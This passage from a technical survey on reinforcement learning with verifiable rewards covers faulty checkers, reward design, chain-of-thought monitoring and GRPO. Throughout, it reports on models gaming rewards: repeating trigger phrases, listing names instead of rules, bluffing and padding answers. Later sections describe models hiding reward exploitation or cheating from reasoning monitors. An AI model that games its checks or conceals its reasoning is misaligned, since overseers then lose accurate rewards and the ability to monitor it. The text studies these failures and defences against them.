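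To measure what comes with a trigger, Egashira's team define its conditional advantage. Let $S_k$ be the set of replies that contain the trigger $k$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage of reply $y$ calculated from the true reward. Then

$$C(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{y \in S_k} A^*(y)$$

A positive value means that replies containing the trigger are right more often than other replies to the same problems. The team measured this value for many three-word phrases before training, then trained OLMo 51 times, rewarding a different phrase in each run. The table shows four of these runs.

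| Rewarded phrase | Share of replies before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt, which contains that phrase, instead of solving the problem. "To the result" and "add the first" are part of normal working, so the policy used them more and still solved most problems, but it stopped improving once the phrases alone earned the reward. Rewarding "let me verify" did almost no harm because the phrase was rare and replies containing it were worse than average, so the policy learned to solve problems without it before the false reward could reinforce it. With four rollouts per problem, a phrase found in 5.9% of replies appears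 in about 22% of the groups of four, compared with 42% for a phrase found in 12.8% of replies.

Initial frequency also explains why rewarding the word "python" had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote the word during training. But tolerating near misses hurt this model more than the others. Its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance the team tried except the smallest, 0.01%, where it plateaued.

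Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, found a similar dependence on the starting point in a simulation with a much simpler policy. When 10% of the accepted replies were wrong at the start, the true success rate rose throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. In all three cases the reward from the faulty checker kept rising.

These results depend on hand-made faults in a single arithmetic task. Within that task they are fairly robust. They held across three random seeds and with two other update rules. Apart from the phrase experiments, they also held in a shorter run on a model with 32 billion weights.

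### Faults in real checkers

Unit tests that accept wrong programs don't always do much damage to training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model with 1.5 billion weights on 250 tasks from MBPP, changing only the tests that decided the reward. One version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other replaced them with about 105 different tests per task.

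After 400 steps, the version with few tests had collected 8.37 points more training reward. On tasks outside the training set, it was only 0.20 points behind, and based on the five repetitions, a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely. But both versions gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points over the original model, depending on the test set, so a loss of 0.75 points would still have been a substantial part of the gain.

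False positives made up about the same share of accepted programs at the end of training as at the start. In two other models, training for 800 steps didn't increase the share either. The untrained models already produced many of the same wrong outputs, so the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made. Zhang also found that all 55 confirmed wrong programs on the task with the most persistent false rewards were different from one another.

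The policy probably had no general trick to learn from these tests. A program that passes because one task's tests include no negative numbers gets no reward on a task whose tests have a different gap. By contrast, "Certainly" gets the reward on every problem.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a real checker fault that a model can exploit on every problem. Each logic puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the reply labels each train correctly, so a reply that lists the eastbound trains by name passes without containing any rule.

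Helff's team used a second check to catch answers that list names instead of stating a rule. It renames every train and car, leaves their properties unchanged, and applies the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. The team trained two copies of a model, one with each check. Under the label check, the reward increasingly exceeded what the renaming check would have given. According to Gupta and Joshi, this gap opened at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. The copy trained with the renaming check showed almost no gap.

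Among models already in use, OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, also sometimes listed names, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. These models differ in many other ways, so the controlled training run is better evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues counted 498 shortcuts, 458 of them on the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named particular cars instead of describing them, which made the shortcut harder to spot.

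Language-model judges can also have general faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge accepted phrases that often open a solution, and 94% of the policy's replies turned into the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten runs on the MATH set collapsed, mostly into empty replies. These policies found replies that the judges wrongly accepted, without tampering with the judges themselves.

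### Wrong reference answers

Two papers from 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other: *An imperfect verifier is good enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye) and *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (Zhu and Kang). Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict to the kind of error each team studied.

Plesner's team reversed the checker's verdicts at random. Reversing every verdict in up to 15% of the groups of rollouts lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that many groups contain only wrong rollouts. Reversing every verdict in such a group still gives all its rollouts the same reward, so the group doesn't change the policy, whereas reversing a single verdict gives one wrong rollout a higher reward than the rest.

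Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers in mathematics with the kind of wrong answers a model tends to give. Scores fell by 1.5 points on average with 10% of the references replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. The loss at 10% is no larger than Plesner's loss from individual reversals, and the tasks were different, so these figures don't show that one kind of error is always worse. Wrong references are worrying mainly because they reward the same mistake every time, so longer training doesn't average out the error.

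Suppose that on the two-aces problem the policy gives the right answer, 0.0045, in 50% of its attempts, the faulty program's 0.0059 in 40%, and some other answer in 10%. If the executed answer is 0.0059, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts 80% of the wrong ones. $J$ for this problem is then 1 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.8, and training pushes the policy toward 0.0059. If one problem in ten were like this and the checker were perfect on the others, the average $J$ would still be high, at 0.82.

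An arbitrary wrong reference would do much less harm here. If the executed answer were 0.31, no reply would match it, every rollout would earn zero, and the problem would simply be wasted. The order changes if all the references are wrong. As Egashira and colleagues summarize Zhu and Kang's results, performance collapsed completely with random reference answers, while wrong answers from a language model still allowed some improvement. With random answers nothing earns a reward, so there is nothing to learn from. And about 16% of the model's supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right, which may account for some of the improvement. (The two summaries differ on whether the wrong answers came from the trained model or another one.)

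When a language model writes the reference programs, as in Loong's loop, errors that the policy shares are more dangerous than isolated ones. Comparing the code's answers with answers reasoned in prose removes most of the isolated errors, which would mainly have wasted computation, but keeps the shared ones.

### Remedies and what they were tested on

If the error rates are known, a developer can correct for random errors by replacing each reward $r$ with

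$$\frac{r-\alpha}{J}$$

With the rates from the first example, an accepted reply counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Right replies then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would under a perfect checker. The corrected rewards get larger and noisier as $J$ approaches zero. In GRPO, the correction has to come after the rewards are normalized within each group, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel an earlier correction.

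Cai and colleagues developed a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate from rechecks during training. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when researchers added false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With ordinary checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong references even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, which makes sense because an average rate doesn't identify the problems on which $J$ is negative. When Gupta and Joshi wrote their survey, nobody had tested these corrections on false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

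Rechecking the answers was the only remedy that worked for wrong references. A developer can't recheck every answer by hand, but can use the policy's replies to decide where to start. If most rollouts agree on one answer and the executed answer matches a smaller group, as in the aces example, either the policy or the program has probably made a common mistake.

Zhang found a similar way to locate weak tests before training. The method samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model, then measures what share of the programs that pass the short test suite fail the longer one. This share predicted fairly well which tasks would later give false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would have removed about half of the false positives. *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a 2026 paper, proposes a more direct test called fuzzing, which means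 feeding the checker many unusual replies before training to see which it wrongly accepts.

Helff's renaming check removed the incentive to list names, but only because the reply was a rule that the checker could apply to a second version of the puzzle. A single number can't be tested this way, so the developer would have to ask for a formula or program instead and try it on new inputs.

Another option, when a trusted checker is too slow or expensive to use throughout, is to use it on only some training steps. Egashira's team tried this with their faulty checkers and found that, with a perfect checker on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" fault, the policy still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning.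 The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect checker.

Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. The problems, replies and rewards recorded during training would be the same whether the accepted replies were right or wrong. So no monitor that uses only this record is guaranteed to detect false positives, and no correction based on it is guaranteed to reduce them without also reducing correct replies.

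Their own method checks a sample of the accepted replies and adjusts the update to make the wrong ones less likely. They tested it on a task where the model had to replace a series of digits. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and the prompt contained a wrong answer that ended in the right two. Plain GRPO reached 99.4% acceptance but only 2.2% true accuracy. When they checked a quarter of the accepted replies, true accuracy reached 95.2%. The model had only half a billion weights, and they had deliberately trained it on some of these wrong answers beforehand, so the method still needs a test on a realistic problem.

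Most of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Qwen models can respond unusually well to poor rewards. One improved on a mathematics test even when its rewards were random, while the Llama model collapsed under fewer reversed verdicts than Qwen tolerated. Only seven studies tested defenses against triggerable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. A developer using another model, or training on finance or medicine, should audit the checker during a short trial run before relying on any of these figures.

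## Deciding what earns reward

Even with a perfect checker, a developer has to decide how much reward a right answer earns and whether to reward anything else. The usual starting point is 1 for a match with the executed answer and 0 for anything else. Developers add other terms to make replies shorter, tidier or more honest about uncertainty, but each one gives the policy another way to raise its reward without solving more problems.

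### One for a match, zero otherwise

The plain rule takes little compute and needs no human labels. As Gupta and Joshi note, researchers have also widely assumed it is hard to game. The average reward is the share of replies the checker accepts, so the training curve is easy to read. There are no weights to tune, and good presentation can't make up for a wrong answer.

Its main weakness is that it gives so little information. One number covers the whole chain of thought, and a problem on which every rollout earns the same reward teaches nothing to a method that compares rollouts. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability of such a tie for $G$ rollouts and a success rate of $p$:

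$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight rollouts fail is under 1% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one that it solves 5% of the time. In one study, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH set. After one pass through the training data, the figure was still 39.9%.

### Format and length

A format reward pays for putting the answer where the checker can find it. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, gives the usual formula:

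$$R = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y} = y] + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{valid format}]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the policy's answer, $y$ is the reference, and each bracket equals 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. Once the policy has learned the format, every rollout earns $\lambda$, so the term no longer affects how rollouts compare. Before that, the term can make up most of the policy's reward. With $\lambda = 1$, the equal weighting that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used, a wrong answer in the correct format earns as much as a correct answer in the wrong format, so a small $\lambda$ is safer. A checker that reads only the box already gives zero to replies without one, so the extra term is mainly useful when a model rarely gets the format right.

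Length penalties save computation, but a badly designed one trains the policy to guess instead of reasoning. Suppose a right reply earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every reply loses 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. An attempt that takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds half the time earns 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 on average, while an instant guess with a 5% chance of being right earns about 0.05. If the penalty applies only to right replies, the long attempt earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is more than the guess. The penalty also needs a cap, or right replies of more than 10,000 tokens would earn less than wrong ones. Some update rules also favor certain lengths, so a change in length may not be due to the reward alone.

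Shorter reasoning can also be harder to follow. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with a length penalty that depended on whether the answer was right. A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether it was readable and contained everything needed to reach the answer. After 200 training steps, the average rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on graduate-level science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on AIME problems. These drops are modest, but a developer who tracks only accuracy and length would miss them.

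### Partial credit

For programming problems, the obvious form of partial credit is the share of tests that a program passes. This gives the policy something to learn from before it can write a fully correct program. But a program that ignores the difficult case can pass nine tests out of ten and earn 0.9 for a wrong solution. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a study in which this kind of credit sped up early learning but did not reliably raise the final pass rate. For numerical answers, credit for near misses resembles the loose tolerance that stalled learning in Egashira's arithmetic experiments.

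Partial credit also goes wrong when it counts what a reply includes and ignores what it should have left out. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with rules that allow or block an action on the basis of ten features, such as the user's role. The model had to name the features behind each decision. Because the rules were programs, the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. Their full reward was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of named features that matter) with recall $R$ (the share of the necessary features that the model named):

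$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The reward used F1, with small penalties subtracted for excessive length and for a wrong decision. If three features matter and the model names eight, including those three, recall is 1 but precision is 3/8, so F1 is about 0.55. A reward based on recall alone would give this answer full marks.

They trained a model with 4 billion weights on several versions of the reward, starting from a true score of 0.731. The "sufficiency" reward in the table measures whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. "Ranking error" is how often the reward gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations in a test before training, with ties counting as half an error.

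| Reward used in training | Ranking error | Final score on that reward | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with penalties | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Right decision only | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |

With the sufficiency and recall rewards, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. With the reward for the decision alone, it was soon right every time and learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The true scores have standard errors of about 0.02, so only the gain from the F1 reward and the loss from the sufficiency reward are clear. In further runs, the sufficiency reward always lowered the true score, but by widely varying amounts. The ranking test requires no training, so it is worth copying. A developer can write pairs of replies in which one is plainly better, include some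 padded replies, and check which reply in each pair the reward scores higher.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A process reward scores the reasoning as it goes along. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, the total is

$$R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

where $x$ is the problem and $z_{1:t}$ is the reasoning up to step $t$. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a network that has learned to judge individual steps. Such models inherit mistakes from their training data. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used collection of judged steps, are wrong.

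Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer check with a learned step scorer and used the product of a reply's step scores as its reward. The 1.5-billion-weight model trained this way solved 31.16% of GSM8K, compared with 71.11% for a separate run with the answer check. The scorer's reward rose quickly during training while the share of right answers barely changed. In one example, the model laid out its work in neat numbered steps but made a basic geometry error. A model with 7 billion weights scored almost the same with either reward, at 92.00% with the step scorer and 92.33% with the answer check.

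Gupta and Joshi describe another policy trained on a step scorer. The policy lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers merely rephrased its replies. Gupta and Joshi also cite evidence that a fixed scorer becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

Agrawal's team propose using the step scorer only when every rollout on a problem fails the answer check. Adding this condition to the product reward brought the small model back to 71.00%. Their full method also compares each step with the steps of other rollouts, taking into account the scores of the steps that follow it. It reached 72.10% on GSM8K, and 27.7% instead of 15.1% on the AMC competition problems. On a group of especially hard problems, an independent scorer rated the reasoning of the model trained this way much higher than that of the model trained on the product reward (0.142 against 0.033). But the model solved no more of these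 problems, and both models were right less than 2% of the time.

Execution can check some steps without a learned scorer. Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, trained a 7-billion-weight coding model to work out what programs do. They ran each program on an input and recorded every statement executed and the value and type of every variable. From this record they generated questions such as which statement runs next, or what a variable contains at a given point. Each question has one answer, which the recorded run confirms. The reward combines the answers to these questions with the prediction of the program's output:

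$$R = 2\big((1-\alpha)R_{\text{output}} + \alpha R_{\text{steps}}\big)$$

$R_{\text{output}}$ is 1 for the right output and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of step questions (up to ten) that the model answers correctly. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and other values gave similar results. For some problems, they reversed the task and asked the model for an input that would produce a given output. Since several inputs might work, they ran the program on the model's suggestion and gave full reward if the output matched.

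The original model averaged 60.8 on seven measures of code reasoning. SFT and rewards for final answers only raised the average to 76.3, and adding step rewards raised it to 80.8, above the 77.9 of a model more than four times its size. But about two-thirds of the gain from step rewards comes from one measure, predicting the path a program takes, which is very similar to the training questions. The average gain on the other six is 1.6 points. Results on programming tests are better evidence that the skill transfers. After further training on writing programs, the model with step rewards averaged 57.1 on these tests, compared with 54.9 for the one without them.

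The program behind an executed answer could supply such questions in a loop like Loong's. For the two aces, it could print the chance that the first card is an ace, 4/52, and the chance that the second is then also an ace, 3/51. The policy would give these values along with its final answer. Asking for them is safer than searching the chain of thought for them, because a correct solution that counts pairs (6 pairs of aces out of 1,326 possible) uses neither number. A faulty program would give faulty intermediate values as well.

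### Guessing and abstaining

Under the plain rule, "I don't know" earns zero, the same as a wrong answer, so the policy has every reason to guess. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering pays when

$$p - (1-p)c > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

At $c = 0$, guessing always raises the expected reward. The threshold is one half at $c = 1$ and three quarters at $c = 3$.

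This calculation assumes that the policy can distinguish the problems it is likely to get right from the rest. If it can't, a large penalty may train it to stop answering. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where 70.1% of its answers were correct. At that accuracy, a policy that treats every problem alike does better by abstaining once the penalty exceeds $p/(1-p)$, or about 2.3. The model ended up abstaining on nearly every problem in two runs with a penalty of about 9, but kept answering in a run with a penalty of about 3.

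Their main subject is bluffing, by which they mean giving an answer that earns reward because the checker can't refute it. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the program fails, a test can confirm this. No set of tests can fully confirm "correct", so if the reward is based on tests, the model also earns it for answering "correct" when the program has a bug that the tests miss.

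Suppose a model earns a reward of $b$ for answering "correct" and $r$ for a working counterexample, and let $p$ be the chance that its counterexample works. On a buggy program, the model earns more on average by looking for the bug than by answering "correct" when $pr > b$. One of the coding models produced a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts, so if $b = 1$, $r$ has to be more than 1.36.

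Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings, including logic problems, two coding models and the abstention task. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse. Most runs well below 1 did, but some just below 1 recovered because the model got better at finding valid answers before it stopped trying. To test this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine models trained with the lottery collapsed, while five of those trained with the checker bluffed more at first but recovered, giving the honest answer at least 60% of the time by the end.

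The reward for counterexamples can be too low or too high. Learning to answer "correct" for working programs can make a model more likely to say it about buggy ones too. With $pr/b$ at 1.25, both coding models at first almost stopped reporting bugs. At 3, they called about half of the working programs buggy. A value of 2 avoided both problems by the end of training. On the logic problems, it helped to start with a high reward for valid answers and reduce it once the model had improved.

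The models that collapsed on the logic problems still represented the difference between true and false internally. A simple classifier that the researchers had fitted to the model's activations before training could still separate the two kinds of problem afterward. All the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion weights, and many of the thresholds are based on single runs.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

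The policy can also state how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty called the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence $q$ and the result $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

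A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore $p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because this reward grows with $p$, the policy still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic penalty, another standard choice, lacks this property. It subtracts $-\log q$ from the reward for a right answer and $-\log(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The policy would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0.

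Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 with the plain reward and 0.03 with the calibrated one, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On mathematics, the calibration errors were 0.26 and 0.10, respectively. On six datasets unlike HotpotQA, the plain reward raised the error from 0.40 before training to 0.46, while the calibrated reward lowered it to 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this method by also using the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

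Calibrated confidence is more flexible than a fixed penalty. With a penalty, the developer has to choose $c$ before training. If the model's stated confidence is accurate, users can instead set their own threshold, ignoring answers below 90% in a hospital and accepting much less in a brainstorming session.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer-only reward doesn't require sound steps, but it favors them somewhat because sound reasoning usually leads to the right answer more often. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this is enough to encourage correct reasoning on the training problems, though it doesn't guarantee that the effect carries over to other problems.

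Rewarding right answers favors sound reasoning less strongly when bad reasoning can easily lead to the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare on MATH-500, where there are many possible answers, but common when models had to pick the better of two replies, where guessing succeeds half the time.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined only replies with right answers and found that the reasoning was worse on problems the model had rarely solved before training. On the problems the model failed to learn, the reasoning also didn't improve during training. Developers would most like a right answer on these hard problems to reflect sound reasoning, but a reward of 1 may be reinforcing luck.

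### Whether the reasoning reflects what drives the answer

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Reasoning can be logically sound without being faithful. One common test is to put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that uses the hint admits it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning models trained with RL admitted using the hint less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another study in which RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

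Written reasoning may sometimes make little difference to how well a model learns. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) compared training with and without a chain of thought. On some tasks, its measures suggested that the reasoning had little influence on the answer and wasn't enough to verify it. Models that answered immediately learned these tasks about as well as models that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first did better by about 18 percentage points.

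Leaving the reasoning unscored doesn't ensure that it will reveal a fault in the reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded the models for exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit while still reasoning about how to stay within it. Across the three tasks, a language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the rollouts that exploited the reward.

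The models mostly reasoned about what the prompt mentioned, so Yan and Hewitt had a language model look at rollouts and their rewards, guess which behavior earned reward, and add the guess to the training prompts. This raised their two detection measures by 24 and 42 percentage points on average, and some models then wrote openly about producing buggy code. The method doesn't require knowing the fault beforehand. However, the prompts now describe the unwanted behavior, so the method makes the fault easier to find but doesn't remove it.

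### Scoring the chain of thought

The main argument against rewarding the reasoning itself, for being sound, readable or honest, is that this could make it less useful for detecting misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If a bad plan in the reasoning lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that training against a monitor of the reasoning could lead a model to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI has since had a policy of not grading the reasoning, which its researchers Korbak, Carroll and Baker call an "ongoing commitment".

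In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally broken its own policy by letting graders see the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept the policy because it still expects enough training pressure on the reasoning to do harm.

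Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The affected grader scored only 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts, and access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on its scores. But according to the review, these tests could miss a rare but important change. If the model had lost reward for mentioning a dangerous goal in one of 1,000 affected rollouts, it might have learned to stop mentioning the goal without any visible change in the average. The reviewer puts the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%. A similar mistake at Anthropic exposed the reasoning in 8% of RL episodes for three of its models. The review also warns that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning, so hiding it from graders doesn't fully protect it.

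The argument for scoring the reasoning is that ordinary training can make it less informative, so developers may need to train it to be more informative. Several methods for doing this have had mixed results. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the prompt includes a cue, such as a hint, that favors a particular answer. The policy earns 4 points for giving that answer and citing the cue as a reason, loses 2 for doing only one of these, and gets 0 for doing neither. This rewards disclosure, but a policy that rightly ignores a bad cue earns less than one that follows it openly.

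*Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a policy when its decisions depended on its written reasoning, but faithfulness did not measurably improve. One explanation is that the policy could earn the reward even if its decisions depended only on whether some reasoning was present, not on its content.

Anwar's team had more success with a reward that doesn't judge what the reasoning says. For each prompt, they sample $n$ rollouts, each with a chain of thought and an output. Let $s_{ik}$ be the probability that the policy gives to output $i$ when it follows chain of thought $k$, and let $L_i$ be the length of that output. The reward for rollout $i$ is

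$$\frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{s_{ii}}{\bar{s}_i}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is the average of $s_{ik}$ over all $n$ chains of thought. The reward is high if a rollout's own reasoning makes its output much more predictable than the reasoning from the other rollouts does. A further constraint limits changes in which outputs follow a given chain of thought, so that the policy can't easily turn its reasoning into a private code.

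They tried this on a coding model they had trained to hide its cheating from a monitor. The share of cheating rollouts that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection only to 3.9%. The method also recovered over half of what was lost to the length penalty on the science questions, while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. But the monitor still missed most of the coding model's cheating, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

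For problems with executed answers, it is better by default not to score the chain of thought. Using questions whose answers are hard to guess and asking for intermediate values both discourage bad reasoning without rewarding the policy for disguising it. A developer who trains the reasoning to be more informative should test the result with monitors not used in the training, and on deliberately planted faults.

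## Turning rewards into weight updates

Once the checker has scored a batch of rollouts, the training program calculates how much more or less likely to make each one, usually with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. These methods compare several rollouts on the same problem, so a problem is useful only if the policy sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

### Why subtract a baseline

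The gradient of the expected reward, which also links the loop to SFT, is an average over every reply the policy could write. The training program can only estimate it from a sample. Each sampled reply contributes its reward times the gradient of its log-probability, and these contributions vary a great deal. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward can make them vary less:

$$\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

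The baseline doesn't change the average gradient, provided it doesn't depend on the reply. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) gives the short proof. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's choices is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities of all possible choices. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and the baseline's average contribution is also zero.

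Subtracting a baseline from the reward can reduce the noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a toy policy has only one trainable number, the log-odds of answering a problem correctly, and its success rate is currently 0.5. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for a right reply and −0.5 for a wrong one. If the reward is 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, then without a baseline the replies contribute 0.5 and 0. These average to the true gradient, 0.25, but neither equals it. With a baseline of 0.5, a right reply contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and a wrong one (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so any single reply gives the true gradient.

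The noise vanishes only at this success rate. At a success rate of 0.25, using the average reward as the baseline cuts the variance by a little more than half. Above two-thirds, this baseline raises the variance of the toy policy, so the average reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best one.

An older rule, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the reward. The value model is usually about as large as the policy and has to be accurate to be useful. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which instead uses the average reward of a group of rollouts as the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), removing the value model leaves two models in memory instead of three, the policy and the reference model.

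The group average depends on the reply being scored, because it includes that reply's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless. In a group of eight, subtracting the average of all eight rewards gives exactly 7/8 of what subtracting the average of the other seven would give. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference.

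### GRPO step by step

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and the checker accepts two of the rollouts. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or 0.433. GRPO computes the advantage of rollout $i$ from its reward $r_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one rollout had been correct, it would have received +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts are correct. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so even the correct steps in a wrong solution get a negative one.

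The next step deals with outdated rollouts. For efficiency, training programs often generate a large batch of rollouts and then make several updates from parts of it. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote them. GRPO therefore computes a probability ratio for each token:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

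Here $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of rollout $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the rollout. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it as the policy changes. To limit how far the policy moves on old data, GRPO clips the ratio to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Each token then gets a score:

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

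GRPO adds up the scores in each rollout, divides the sum by the rollout's length $|y_i|$, and averages the results over the group. The update changes the weights to raise this average.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it. If the rollout was right, updates raise this probability until it reaches 0.36, where the token stops contributing to the gradient. If the rollout was wrong, updates lower it until it reaches 0.24. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient active when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, so later updates can still correct it.

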